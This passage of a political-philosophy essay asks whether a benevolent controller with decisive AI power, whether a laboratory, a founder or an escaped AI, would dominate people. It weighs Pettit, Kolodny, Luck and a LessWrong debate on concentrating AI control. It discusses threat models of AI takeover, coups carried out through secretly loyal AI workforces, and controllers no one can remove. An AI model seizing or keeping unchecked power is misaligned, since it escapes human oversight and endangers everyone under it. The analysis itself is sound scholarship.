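### A century under a kind master

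The probability view may be less favourable to the generous laboratory than it first seems, because small risks build up over time. Suppose a controller has a 0.1 per cent chance of abusing its power each year. The chance of at least one abuse in a century is then 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 per cent. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, it is about 63 per cent. These yearly rates are illustrative, since there is no record from which to estimate them.

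The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, whereas much of our uncertainty would be about what kind of controller we had. Suppose there is an even chance that the controller is perfectly safe, and that otherwise it has a 1 per cent chance of abuse each year. The chance of abuse within a century is then half of 63 per cent, or about 32 per cent. If a century passed without abuse, the chance that the controller was safe would rise from 50 to about 73 per cent. That change matters to someone who measures freedom by probability, but a republican would reply that the controller could do as much harm on the last day of the century as on the first.

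Decisive power also makes abuse harder to undo. If a government with rivals and voters abuses its power, the abuse may last only until they remove it from office. If each abuse lasted a year, a yearly risk of 1 per cent would mean about one year of abuse per century. If nobody could ever reverse the abuse, the same risk would mean about 37 years of it per century on average, and a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about five. The liberal therefore has a strong reason to object to a controller that nobody could stop, even one unlikely to misbehave in any particular year.

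Succession is also a problem, as it was for people with kindly masters long before AI. A slave who trusts her master completely may know nothing about his heir. Suppose human controllers hand over to a new leader every ten years, and each new leader has a one-in-twenty chance of being a tyrant. Over ten handovers, the chance of at least one tyrant is about 40 per cent. It could be higher if tyrants are especially keen to get the job. An AI controller would not die, but it might replace itself with a newer system, and people would then have to ask whether the new one was as kind as the old.

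A liberal who takes these figures seriously will want many of the protections that republicans want. But he would be satisfied by anything that made the yearly risk low enough, such as better-chosen leaders or a more reliably trained machine, while a republican would still object to the power to interfere.

### How remote a threat must be

In *Freedom as Independence* (2016), Christian List and Laura Valentini agree with republicans that freedom must be robust. On their view, a person is free to do something only if nobody would stop her in any of a range of nearby possible situations, including some in which other people's wishes were different. But they side with Pettit's critics in counting a constraint as a loss of freedom even when it is not arbitrary.

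List and Valentini have some reason to depart from Pettit. He wrote in 1997 that even a prison term need not take away a person's freedom if the power that imposes it is not arbitrary. Boccacci objects that someone locked in a cell is obviously unfree in a significant way, even if she keeps her standing as a citizen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community where known, non-arbitrary rules settle every detail of life, so that its members have no masters but can choose almost nothing. If List and Valentini are right, a state with decisive AI power would reduce its citizens' freedom even if those citizens controlled it perfectly, though they might have good reasons to accept the loss.

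Carter and Shnayderman object that nobody could have freedom as independence. The coalition problem explains why. If freedom requires that nobody would interfere in any nearby situation, and there is always a nearby situation in which other people gang up on me, then I am never free to do anything. Whether this objection is fair depends on which situations count as nearby.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus raised the same objection to Pettit with a story about a former Soviet general in Ukraine who maintained a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the man and had nothing to do with him. He granted that he would have been a little less secure than he thought, but found it absurd to say that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

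Some republicans avoid this result by saying that domination requires a social relationship, in which each party takes account of what the other may do. Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, rejects this requirement because people can live at the mercy of someone they don't know about. He accepts that the general made people less free, but he excludes a threat if it wouldn't come from an intentional act (an earthquake, for example), if it couldn't damage a person's standing as a citizen, or if it would materialise only in a world too unlike ours, such as one where human psychology was very different. Low probability alone doesn't exclude a threat. By his test, a laboratory that secretly gained decisive power would make people less free, as the general did, even if it had no interest in using that power.

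The limit about psychology is harder to apply to an AI controller. A human general could have a breakdown next week, so the world in which he fires his missiles is not very different from this one. A world in which a well-meaning machine turns on people could be more or less different from ours, depending on how its makers built it and how well they understood it.

Bryan uses remote threats to find weaknesses in institutions. If a retired general can keep nuclear missiles, somebody has failed to regulate weapons or to enforce the law. Citizens of countries with good warning systems and missile defences are less exposed to him. So a republican who learns of such a threat should ask which protection is missing. Bryan's remedies include international monitoring and rules that apply in every country. He admits such rules would limit citizens' power to decide for themselves, which republicans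 also care about.

If the general makes people unfree, so do many others in his position. Paul Sagar pointed out that the oil exporters' cartel OPEC could raise its prices dramatically at any time, and thought it implausible that this power makes everyone in the world unfree. Bryan says republicans should accept that it does, and gives Google as another example. But if cartels and technology companies already make everyone unfree, learning that a new controller would too tells us little until we know how much worse it would be. Pettit's scale of difficulty and danger helps us compare them, because OPEC has to worry about rival producers and angry governments, whereas a controller with decisive power would not have to worry about anyone.

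### Less valuable liberty

Boccacci thinks the debate has gone wrong because both sides treat domination as a question of how much freedom a person has. He keeps the liberal measure of freedom and agrees that a kindly master may reduce a person's total freedom only a little, or even raise it. But he argues that domination makes the freedom people have less valuable.

One argument against domination is that it interferes with planning. Boccacci describes a slave who can have lunch now and coffee later, which is worth 20 units of satisfaction to her, or coffee now and lunch later, which is worth 17. If her master may call her away before she has the second, she may take the coffee first to be safe. On Boccacci's figures, taking the coffee first makes sense only if the chance of being called away is above 60 per cent, and she may have no idea what the chance is. Workers often cannot tell how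 likely their boss is to dismiss them, whereas a woman whose husband becomes violent whenever he drinks may know when to sleep elsewhere. Boccacci concludes that the woman may be better able to plan than the worker, though domination may harm her more in other ways.

He also thinks people value freedom partly because it helps them become autonomous. A slave may be free to practise any religion without risk of punishment, and still adopt her master's out of fear and admiration. She still has all her options, but they have done little to help her live by her own beliefs.

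These losses depend on how people respond to the master, so they might not arise under a controller that stayed out of sight or was easy to predict. Boccacci's remaining point does not depend on people's responses. He holds that being able to speak, worship and associate freely is valuable partly because it helps make up the status of a free citizen, which a slave cannot have, however many liberties her master allows her. A republican could answer that lacking this status is exactly what Pettit means by being unfree, and that Boccacci has only redescribed a loss in the quantity of freedom as a loss in its value.

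But the move does let him say, as neither side easily can, that the generous laboratory might give people far more freedom than they have ever had, and that this freedom might still be worth less to them than its amount suggests, because they would hold it as a concession from somebody above them.

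## The case that the real wrong is inferiority

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that when we complain about masters, we mostly object to having somebody above us. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that familiar political ideas, such as the demand that a state justify itself, rest on a claim that no person should stand above or below another. In an article of the same name, Kolodny (2024) adds that much of what looks like concern for individual freedom is really unease about inequality between people. On this view, a slave's main complaint against a kindly master is that he ranks above her, rather than that he could impose his will on her.

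Kolodny imagines a state that has met everyone's needs fairly and uses force only as a private person might justifiably use it in defence. Most of us would still expect it to justify ruling us. According to *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?* (Sharp, 2023), Kolodny concludes that our complaint must be about hierarchy, not material conditions or force, because the state, "when the robes and badges are stripped away", is other people. The generous laboratory resembles this state because it supports everyone and forces nobody. Kolodny could therefore object to the people who run it without first showing that they have reduced anyone's freedom.

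### What makes someone an inferior

For Kolodny, a social hierarchy consists of differences in power, authority or regard. Authority here means only that people habitually obey someone, whether or not they ought to. Regard covers the respect, courtesy and willingness to help that a person gets from others. Slavery is the extreme case of one person's power over another. In a caste system, a low-caste woman may have no particular master, yet every member of a higher caste ranks above her, partly because they have more power over other people. In every case, the parties must be individual human beings who have a real relationship with each other.

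Many differences in power do no harm, and Kolodny explains this with what he calls tempering factors. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, mentions flight attendants, whose power over passengers ends with the flight, and teachers, who can give students orders only about certain things. A difference in power is also tempered if the encounter is brief, if the weaker party can easily leave, or if the two people are equals in some other relationship that matters to them, as when one of two old friends is the other's boss.

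Kolodny admits that the state has hardly any of these features. It lasts, it reaches into most of life, and anyone who leaves one state ends up in another. Decisive AI power would be even harder to escape, because a person who emigrated would still be within its reach.

For cases like this, Kolodny gives further conditions under which officials can keep their power without being anyone's superiors. There must be impersonal reasons for the office to exist, and its holder should have no more discretion than those reasons require. Officials should live under the decisions they make and answer to citizens without citizens having to answer to them. Everyone subject to the power should also have an equal opportunity to influence how officials use it, a condition he calls Equal Influence.

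Sharp considers the objection that a million slaves who elect their next master are still slaves. He answers on Kolodny's behalf that voting is only part of the remedy, which also needs regular elections and representatives who see themselves as bound by the voters' will. Wilson (2024), in a review also called *The Pecking Order*, specifies that the people must be able to decide who holds office, overrule officials, and give them instructions that they actually follow.

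Elizabeth Anderson's article "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) shaped much of this discussion. Anderson holds that egalitarians should oppose relationships in which some people dominate, exploit or demean others, and should seek a society whose members live as a democratic community. Republicans share part of this view, and Pettit connects it with his eyeball test. Kolodny thinks hierarchy is objectionable even between people who would never have had a valuable relationship, and Wilson expects most of Anderson's followers to accept some objections of this kind. Kolodny treats claims to equal relationships as a defence against hierarchy, while Wilson thinks people may be entitled to such relationships in their own right, because they need lasting assurance that others will not try to subordinate them.

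### Torvald and Nora

Pettit's 2026 comparison of the two theories focuses largely on what the parties notice and feel. On his reading of Kolodny, greater power makes one person another's superior only if it registers between them, which can happen because the stronger party uses or endorses the power or because the weaker party submits to it. He endorses it if, for instance, he welcomes it, accepts gifts meant to placate him, or wants others to think more highly of him for having it. She submits if she worries about what he may do, feels grateful that he uses his power kindly or not at all, or acts as if she felt these things. Domination requires only that the stronger party know what he could do.

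Pettit illustrates the difference with Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, in which law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose Torvald felt only goodwill towards her and even regretted having this power. Pettit says his attitude would solve Nora's problem if it were subordination. It would not end his domination of her, because the law would still let him do as he liked if he changed his mind.

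The example is less clear than Pettit suggests. If submission alone is enough for subordination, Nora could remain Torvald's inferior because she was grateful to him, whatever he felt. A husband can also be devoted to his wife and still enjoy being the one who decides, in which case he endorses his power, in Kolodny's sense, rather than disowning it. Many kindly masters are like this, since they expect thanks. Kolodny's theory would therefore imply that most kindly masters wrong their dependants. The only exceptions would be masters who took no pleasure in their position and whose dependants neither feared nor thanked them.

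Kramer's giant, who moves to the hills to avoid ever interfering with the villagers, may be a case of domination without inferiority. Icardi says that on Kolodny's view the villagers are not the giant's inferiors, although republicans would say that the giant dominates them.

Pettit thinks law plays a very different role in his theory than in Kolodny's. Laws that restrain the powerful end domination simply by being in force, as antibodies protect people who have never heard of them. But subordination might end through a change in attitudes without any law, and might survive a new law if people still felt and acted like inferiors. Pettit adds that on Kolodny's view the weak ought to cultivate indifference or defiance, and have only themselves to blame if they submit.

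That would be a harsh thing to tell a frightened slave, but Kolodny doesn't have to say it. He holds that people have claims on the state to prevent or undo hierarchies, and someone can have a complaint without being responsible for removing its cause.

### Four controllers

The table applies both theories to four hypothetical controllers that each hold decisive AI power and have never harmed anyone. The last entry under Kolodny is an inference from his general claims.

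| Controller | Does it dominate people? (Pettit) | Does it make people inferiors? (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|
| A founder who enjoys his rank | Yes | Yes |
| A founder who disowns it | Yes | Perhaps not, if nobody fears or thanks him |
| A faceless company | Yes | The company cannot, but the people who decide for it can |
| An AI with no human behind it | Yes, if it is an agent and knows its power | Apparently not |

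The founder who enjoys his rank likes to hear petitions and expects people to stand when he enters. His kindness doesn't help him on Kolodny's theory, and may make matters worse if people are grateful for it.

The founder who disowns his rank lives modestly, refuses honours and wishes he had never gained such power. For Pettit, nothing important has changed. Kolodny would have to ask how the founder's power affects everybody else, because people who knew he could ruin them would probably worry, however modestly he lived. Giving up the power would be the easiest way to end that worry, so both theories may support the same remedy. On Pettit's reading of Kolodny, however, the founder could also stop being anyone's superior by keeping his power secret. That is an odd remedy, and republicans can fairly count it against a theory that depends so much on what people notice.

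If the founder runs the systems that everyone relies on, he is more like an official, and Kolodny's conditions for officials apply to him. He might hold a fair vote on every important decision and carry out every result. Pettit points out that Kolodny's conditions could be rules that citizens force on officials or standards that officials choose to observe. He quotes Kolodny's remark that Equal Influence can rest on the "disposition" of those with greater power. If a disposition is enough, the founder satisfies Equal Influence by choosing to hold and obey these votes. But if, as Wilson reports, the people must also be able to overrule and remove him, a founder whom nobody could stop would fail. Kolodny would then be closer to the republicans than Pettit's comparison suggests, though Kolodny leaves open whether a state needs Equal Influence at all to avoid subordinating its citizens.

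The company has no founder, and its committees change every few months. Kolodny thinks it would be a "category mistake" to rank a person below a corporate body, so his complaint has to be about the individuals who decide for it. They might be hard to identify, and each might have very little discretion. Pettit avoids this difficulty because he regards the company itself as an agent that can dominate.

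Icardi objects more generally that people can be in an inferior position when nobody in particular is their superior. Kolodny (2025) replies in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation* with the example of a taxi driver who passes a black passenger and picks up a white one standing behind him. The driver doesn't interfere with anyone's choice, and the white passenger has no power over the black one. But society gives white people more power than black people, and Kolodny counts each white person as a superior for that reason. A company that gave its favourites better AI than everyone else could create superiors in the same way, even if its own managers were hard to identify.

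### A machine with nobody behind it

Some writers have already applied Kolodny's theory to automated government. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automated government would serve social equality as well as freedom, and cite an earlier paper by Kolodny to support their claim that automated systems cannot be our social superiors. Müller (2023), in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*, answers that the people who deploy such systems remain in power, and that automation only limits how they can use that power.

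Müller's answer works for a laboratory that governs through its models, but not for an AI that has escaped human control. Kolodny wrote in his 2025 replies that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. He was answering a critic who had not asked about machines, but his claim seems to imply that if an AI ruled everyone alike, nobody would be anybody's inferior, even if we were all its pets, as Sparrow fears.

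This inference is open to objection. Kolodny rejects comparisons between persons and collectives because the two do not belong on the same scale. But a single AI that talked to people, gave them orders and expected deference would be much more like an individual than a company is. Someone could extend the theory by dropping the word "natural", though this would weaken its connection with the pecking order of social animals, to which Kolodny traces our dislike of inferiority.

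Kolodny also recognises other complaints. People have claims to better lives and rights against the invasion of their bodies and perhaps their property, but a kind AI would respect both. Pettit reports that Kolodny accepts that subjection to an alien power may be objectionable in itself. This objection would still apply to a kind AI, and it is very nearly the republican complaint.

Sparks and Jayaram offer another explanation of what would be missing. A citizen judged by an official can judge him in return and blame him for acting in bad faith. Sparks and Jayaram compare this with a caste system, where the lower castes may not reproach the upper ones. People can criticise a machine's decisions, but resenting the machine usually makes no sense. Sparks and Jayaram make an exception for an AI advanced enough to have something like a will, which describes the controller here. But it is doubtful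 that blaming such a machine would make anyone more equal to it, since it could ignore the blame.

### Where the theories part

Suppose courts and voters could reliably overrule a laboratory, but people still treated its staff as an aristocracy, giving them the best tables and laughing at their jokes. If this deference had nothing to do with a power to interfere, Pettit would have little to object to, because people would still pass his eyeball test. Kolodny could call it an unmerited difference in regard and want to change how people treated one another. Kolodny would also advise the founder who enjoys his rank to change his attitude, which Pettit would see as only an improvement in manners.

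Kolodny calls domination an "unstable amalgam" of two concerns, one about invasion and the other about social hierarchy. He thinks that once we separate them, there is nothing left for domination to explain. The kind AI is a good test of this view, because it invades nobody and, if only natural persons can be superiors, ranks above nobody. Anyone who thinks that people living under it still have a complaint, apart from the risk that it will change its behaviour, has a reason to prefer Pettit's theory or to extend Kolodny's.

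Kolodny must also explain why inferiority matters in itself. Sharp points out that Kolodny bases people's claims to better conditions on recognisable interests, such as the interest in a flourishing life, but names no comparable interest behind their claims against inferiority. Sharp also wonders why being under someone's power and getting less respect than others should count as the same kind of wrong. According to PhilPeople's summary of a 2024 paper, Jake Zuehl goes further and argues that all hierarchy consists in differences of respect. If he is right, the founder would not make people his inferiors merely by having power over them.

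Republicans have to answer Kolodny's charge that nobody could ever escape domination. Pettit replies by distinguishing a power that somebody holds from one that might arise. Republicans also have trouble with bad offers. Icardi imagines an employer who offers an unemployed man work at a very low wage in terrible conditions. Pettit's theory hardly captures what is wrong with this, since it doesn't count a refusable offer as interference. Icardi suspects that Kolodny's theory misses it too, because this may be a single encounter in which the employer can demand only so much and the man is in principle free to walk away.

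## The case for accepting a good master

Someone can agree with Pettit that a generous controller would dominate everyone and still think people should accept one. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, has said that he would like to be the "family pet" of intelligent machines, which would look after him all the time. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck 2024), a reply to Sparrow, quotes him and uses a comparison with flying to explain why it matters whether he is right. People board planes although some crash, because most land safely. If the best they could hope for was a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay at home whatever the odds of a crash. Sparrow thinks life under a friendly superintelligence would be like the hijacking. If Sparrow is right, we need not work out how likely the machine is to be unfriendly, unless the alternatives to building it are even worse.

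### God as a kindly master

As Luck lays it out, Sparrow argues that we should want to be free, so we should not want anything to dominate us. Since a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, Sparrow concludes that we should not want one to exist.

He then puts God in the machine's place. The God of the Old Testament, who had a part in the deaths of Job's children, would plainly count as a dominator, so Luck uses the philosopher Richard Swinburne's more favourable account. Swinburne's God knows everything, can do anything and is free from irrational influences. Swinburne concludes that God is perfectly good, because God always knows the best action and nothing could tempt God to do another. Sparrow's reasons apply even to this God. God's goodness gives people no control over God. God might consult them before sending a flood, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed,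 and nobody can look God in the eye as an equal. Sparrow's doubt about whether a machine that could not want to harm us would be an agent at all also applies to God. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that there is no God. Luck expects people who want God to exist, whether or not they believe, to reject one of the argument's steps instead.

Sparrow could accept the conclusion, as some atheists would. The comparison with God also supports accepting a benevolent machine less than it seems to. Swinburne derives God's goodness from God's nature, so people who want his God to exist want a being that could never turn on them. A machine's goodness would depend on its engineers, who might fail. Building a superintelligence would also put everyone under its power, including people who objected, whereas hoping that God exists imposes nothing on anyone.

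### Optimal freedom

Luck would qualify the first step, that we should want to be free. He imagines that a friendly superintelligence gives people technologies that make them decadent and fearful. To protect their luxury, they attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or might soon build one, until they have destroyed or subjugated all other sentient life. He compares a machine that cannot act against humanity's interests, and so lets this happen, with one that can and stops it. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though the machine in it dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be free, but not so free that nothing could dominate us "for the right reasons". The right kind of dominator would leave people as much freedom as possible and step in only when interfering would do more good than harm. For example, it would let a parent scold a child too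 harshly, but it would stop one from burning a child with a cigarette.

A republican can agree about the aliens and still want freedom just as much. In the first future, humanity holds decisive power over everyone else in the galaxy, which is what republicans object to. Attacking one's neighbours is also not a basic liberty, since people could not all enjoy it at once. The story shows that somebody should be able to stop humanity from attacking others, but not that this somebody should also be able to do anything else it likes to people, with nobody able to overrule it.

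Luck's phrase "optimal freedom" also blurs the difference between rarely interfering and having less power to interfere. A controller might make people somewhat freer by putting parts of their lives beyond its reach, but it would then be less of a master and not just a better one.

Luck says that developing a friendly superintelligence might well be very bad, and he is not confident that the superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. In the end he argues only that, if it were, the loss of freedom would not be what made developing it bad. Richard Price came close to saying the same of perfectly wise and good men, though he was sure that none existed.

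### Weapons that anyone could build

A defender who doubts that any controller would be perfectly good can still argue that people need a controller. 80,000 Hours lists several dangers that concentrated power might reduce. A developer without competitors would have no reason to skimp on safety to stay ahead. If one country held all the power, great powers could not go to war with one another. And fewer people could use AI to make biological weapons.

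Seth Herd gives the starkest version of the argument in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He supposes that developers have learned to make AI obey its owners, and that many owners have systems able to improve themselves. Any owner could hide, let the system grow stronger and then attack, and whoever attacked first would probably win. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma that many players play only once. Most of them may want peace, but the most vicious can gain everything by attacking first.

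Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of launching such an attack. With one owner, the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent. With ten it is about 1 per cent, and with a thousand it is about 63 per cent. These figures are invented, and the comparison relies on the assumptions that nobody can defend against an attack and that a sole owner would be no worse than the average person. The second assumption is doubtful if the owner had fought to become the only one.

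Herd defended concentration at more length in a written debate with a LessWrong user called cousin_it. They still disagreed after a month of exchanging and revising their statements. In Herd and cousin_it (2026), *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?*, Herd argues that if powerful AI were widely shared, the only way to prevent such attacks would be to watch everybody all the time. Whoever did the watching would then hold the concentrated power that sharing was supposed to avoid. So he thinks that the fewer people who control powerful AI at first, the better. He doesn't apply this to today's models or their immediate successors, which he thinks might do more good if many people controlled them.

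cousin_it answers that threatening the whole world gets harder as technology improves, because the world's defences improve too. Someone else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Large weapons, such as nuclear missiles, would be even easier to detect. One commenter replied that this is a bet on defence winning against every such weapon, when a single exception would be enough for disaster. cousin_it conceded that there might be an exception, but thought that stronger AI elsewhere might discover it in time, and that overlords were a much more certain danger.

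That exchange leaves open whether the exception exists. Even if Herd is right about the weapons, he still has to show that the controller must be unchecked. A body that courts or voters could overrule might be able to stop the weapon-makers, provided it could act quickly enough. 80,000 Hours thinks that some mixture of regulation, international agreements and technical progress could deal with these dangers without a benevolent dictator. It also warns that a contest to become the one controller could raise the stakes and make everyone more reckless. Herd himself says that a small group would probably be safer than one person, and that it would be much better if a democratic process directed the group. He and cousin_it both say they would rather nobody built such AI, or that people built AI that followed human morality instead of simply obeying its owner.

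### Whether secure power improves people

Herd's most unusual claim is that absolute power would probably make its holder a better person. He grants that powerful people have usually behaved badly, but blames the struggle for power. Deposed kings were often killed, and fear of this made kings cruel. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would have nothing to fear. He could learn the truth by asking, and could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd thinks most people wish others more good than harm, and that circumstances shape character over time, so he expects decades of safety to bring out the best in most rulers.

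He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at between 1 and 10 per cent if one of the people most likely to gain control does so, and says he is very uncertain. He also thinks that sadists and psychopaths, though rare, are more common among the powerful than among the rest of us.

cousin_it replies with history. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, which suggests that how a ruler treats people depends mostly on how much power he has over them. An overlord with superintelligence would not need forced labour, as Leopold did. But the early United States did not need the labour of Native Americans either, and this did not protect them. An overlord might also prefer other creatures to human beings, or try to remake people according to his religion. cousin_it doesn't expect a wise AI to restrain him, because rulers like yes-men and would choose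 a yes-man AI.

The Leopold example also counts against Herd because Leopold faced no personal danger from the Congolese, so fear cannot explain what he did to them. Greed explains it better, and Herd can answer that a ruler who already had everything would have little to be greedy for. That may be true of rubber, but some goods stay scarce however rich a ruler becomes. A commenter pointed out that people who are physically safe still worry about what others think of them, and that a dictator might want to control culture to keep his subjects' good opinion. Herd agreed that this was a concern, but thought the easiest way to win good opinions would be to give people what they wanted.

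Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. Nobody would expect a three-year-old overlord to grow into the best version of himself if the AI gave him whatever he asked for and he never met a difficulty unless he requested one, and an adult with unlimited power might not fare much better. Herd replied that he did not expect anyone's values to change, because an average person's present values would be good enough. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that secure power improves character. It is also easier to defend, because it requires only that a ruler care a little about other people and be able to help them while giving up almost nothing. But it leaves open how the ruler would treat people whose wishes conflict with something he cares about more.

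On Herd's theory, rulers improve when nobody can threaten them, so a court that could remove a ruler would bring back the fear that makes rulers cruel. But democracies already reduce much of this fear by letting defeated leaders retire safely. A president who expects to lose an election has far less to fear than a king who expects to be executed. So if fear corrupts rulers, we could remove most of it by protecting them after they leave office, while keeping the power to remove them.

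### Parents and dictators

Republicans themselves have accepted some power that the people under it cannot control. Luck gives the example of parents, drawing on Gheaus (2020). *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination* argues that raising children always involves some domination. Children need affectionate adults who make many decisions on the spot, and a parent whom officials watched all day could hardly be close to a child. Some of a parent's unchecked power is therefore justified, although still regrettable.

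Gheaus's conclusions would limit the power of most kindly masters. She argues that parents should have only as much unchecked power as their children's interests require, so they should not be able to refuse a vaccination that would benefit a child. They should also let children make more decisions as they mature. Above all, parents should not be able to shut out other adults who care for the child, because a child with several sources of care can turn to someone else if her parents fail her. Gheaus rejects relying on parents' virtue, since the evidence of abuse and neglect shows how often it fails.

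The reasons for parental power also don't carry over to adults. Gheaus judges power over children by whether it serves their interests, because children are not yet entitled to control it themselves. Adults are entitled to control the power others have over them, and Luck accepts that adults are not vulnerable as children are. He uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. Children also grow up, whereas people might fall further behind a superintelligence every year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a relationship can be valuable as a whole without being valuable in every part. Children's rights made families better by reducing parents' arbitrary power. Similarly, life under a good controller might be worth having, but it would still be better if people could overrule the controller.

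In an emergency, usually a war, the Roman Republic could give one man extraordinary power over other adults. The Senate would ask a consul to name a dictator, who served for no more than six months. According to the historian Livy, Cincinnatus left his farm to take up the office in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after sixteen days. Machiavelli, whom modern republicans count among their predecessors, defended the dictatorship in his *Discourses*. He pointed out that the dictator had a short term, a particular task and no authority to abolish the Senate or the other offices of state.

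These limits depended on Roman soldiers putting the Republic before their general. Sulla marched his army on Rome and became dictator with no fixed term in 82 BC, and Julius Caesar, after winning a civil war, became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both men used the old title, but nobody could force them to give it up any longer.

A controller with a decisive lead in AI would be in a position more like Sulla's than Cincinnatus's, even if he had Cincinnatus's character. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that leaders could make a whole AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, so they would not need an army of willing people. 80,000 Hours adds that strikes and uprisings would achieve nothing once machines did all the work and the fighting. A human dictator eventually dies, but AI systems could keep enforcing his wishes forever. If he ruled the whole world, no foreign power could remove him. Even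 if he sincerely announced a six-month term, everyone would have to rely on him to keep his word.

Luck finds further support for a good master in an aside from Pettit's 1997 book. After setting out what a republic should do to prevent domination, Pettit worries that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a republic. Luck takes this to suggest that Pettit might welcome such a ruler. But Pettit's republic guards against arbitrary power in the state itself, and he worries that human beings may not be good enough to sustain it. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent tax inspector or judge there, subject to the same appeals and dismissals as anyone else. That gives a republican a reason to want reliable AI in public office, but not an AI that nobody could remove.

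### One master or many

Republicans disagree about how freedom should guide action. Pettit's followers mostly treat non-domination as a goal to promote. On that view, accepting some domination could be right when it prevents more elsewhere. The philosopher Rainer Forst treats non-domination as a constraint on how anyone may treat people, even in pursuit of good ends. On his view, a controller might not be justified in putting people under its power even if doing so would free them from other masters.

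The goal-based view supports trades of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary society with no law, where everyone is at the mercy of whoever is stronger at the moment. People there become freer when a state takes over and enforces public rules, even though the state is far stronger than the bullies it replaces. A defender could say that a good controller would do the same for the world. But a state makes people freer only if they are not at its mercy too, and the controller would answer to nobody.

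To see whether one controller could still reduce total domination, suppose that a woman has ten basic liberties. Her employer can interfere at will in two of them and her husband in three others. A controller then arrives who would punish either man for interfering, so neither dominates her any longer. But the controller can interfere at will in all ten of her liberties, when only five were exposed before.

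The result may differ for someone who is already at the mercy of several people. Suppose that a woman's husband, landlord, employer and local police chief can each interfere at will in all ten of her liberties, and that one controller then replaces them all. If we count the liberties exposed to somebody, the total stays at ten. If we count each master's power over each liberty separately, it falls from forty to ten. So one controller can reduce total domination only for people whose masters already have overlapping power over much of their lives, and only if we count masters as well as liberties. Neither count depends on whether the controller is good, so a republican has to ignore how good or bad the masters are when choosing between one good master and many bad ones.

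If we judge by the number of masters people have, a single controller looks best in Herd's world, where thousands of people might each be able to kill everybody. If they could do so without much danger to themselves, everyone would be at the mercy of all of them, and having one controller instead would be a great improvement. It would be a much worse choice for people who now live under decent laws with few masters.

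A defender can also appeal to goods other than freedom, starting with survival. Suppose a free and safe world is worth 1 and human extinction is worth 0. Suppose also that a controller would remove all risk of extinction, an assumption that favors the defender, but might turn out to be bad, making the world worth no more than extinction. The table shows how high the chance of extinction without a controller must be for accepting one to be the better bet.

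| Chance that the controller turns out bad | If life under a good master is worth 0.9 | If it is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 11 per cent | 51 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 19 per cent | 55 per cent |

The rows use the ends of Herd's range. If a bad controller would be as much worse than extinction as a free world is better, the figures in the bottom row rise to 29 and 65 per cent. In this example, the result depends more on how much having a master matters than on how likely the master is to be bad. So a defender of the trade must answer the republicans as well as find a trustworthy controller. The defender must also compare the controller with the best alternative, which might be an inspection regime that people could check, rather than with a world in which nobody does anything about the weapons.

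### A guardian who leaves

The trade would be easier to accept if the controller held decisive power only until the danger had passed. Roman emergencies ended when the enemy withdrew, but the knowledge of how to build a weapon persists, so Herd's argument gives no date on which a guardian could safely resign. It could do so only after others had developed good enough defences, or institutions strong enough to enforce a ban. If cousin_it is right that defences keep pace with attacks, the world may not need a guardian at all. Someone who wants a temporary guardian has to believe that defences will work eventually but will come too late without one. Otherwise, they should acknowledge that the guardian would be permanent.

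A guardian that meant to stay in power would make the same promises as a temporary one. How it treats people who might replace it is better evidence. A temporary guardian would let others set its term and task. It would share vaccines and detection systems as soon as they were ready, and hand over parts of its work, much as Gheaus thinks parents should leave more to their children as they mature. It would also employ people in the army and the data centres who could still stop it by refusing to obey. If its powers grew while the threat shrank, or if it always found a new emergency, people should conclude that it meant to stay.

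Much would also depend on whose orders the AI systems followed. If they obeyed whoever held a public office, a guardian could pass on control by handing over that office, but systems loyal to a particular leader would stay loyal to him after he formally resigned. Forethought warns that such loyalties might be secret and hard to detect, and it recommends that governments buy critical AI from several independent suppliers and increase their oversight of the leading projects. These precautions would help most before any lead became decisive, because a guardian with decisive power could permit all inspections and still end them whenever it liked.

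## Whether good character, promises or AI training can bind a controller

A well-meaning controller might try to satisfy republicans by restraining itself. It could rely on its good character, promise to follow certain rules or, if it were an AI, depend on training that left it unable to turn on people. Ulysses's self-restraint worked only because his sailors held him to his earlier orders. Nobody could hold a controller with decisive power to its earlier commitments unless it gave them the power to do so.

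### Character

Suppose the founder of a laboratory with decisive power is an exceptionally decent person. Republicans want to reduce his power over others rather than improve his character, so they don't need to find any fault in him. Pettit thinks that people who are dominated always have a complaint, but don't always have an offender to blame. They may have to take the complaint to a bystander, such as a state that could change the law. Pettit warns that turning every complaint into an accusation makes politics look like a matter of censuring wrongdoers, when the real job is to understand and rebuild institutions. People may therefore be right to complain about the founder's power even if he has done nothing wrong.

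Suppose the founder then adopts Kolodny's conditions for officials as a personal code, which on Pettit's reading might be enough to stop him from being anyone's superior. Pettit agrees that most of these conditions would help protect people from a state that might single them out, but only if citizens impose them on officials through a constitution that the citizens themselves uphold. People couldn't tell from their own treatment whether they were living under a code or a constitution until the founder wanted to make an exception.

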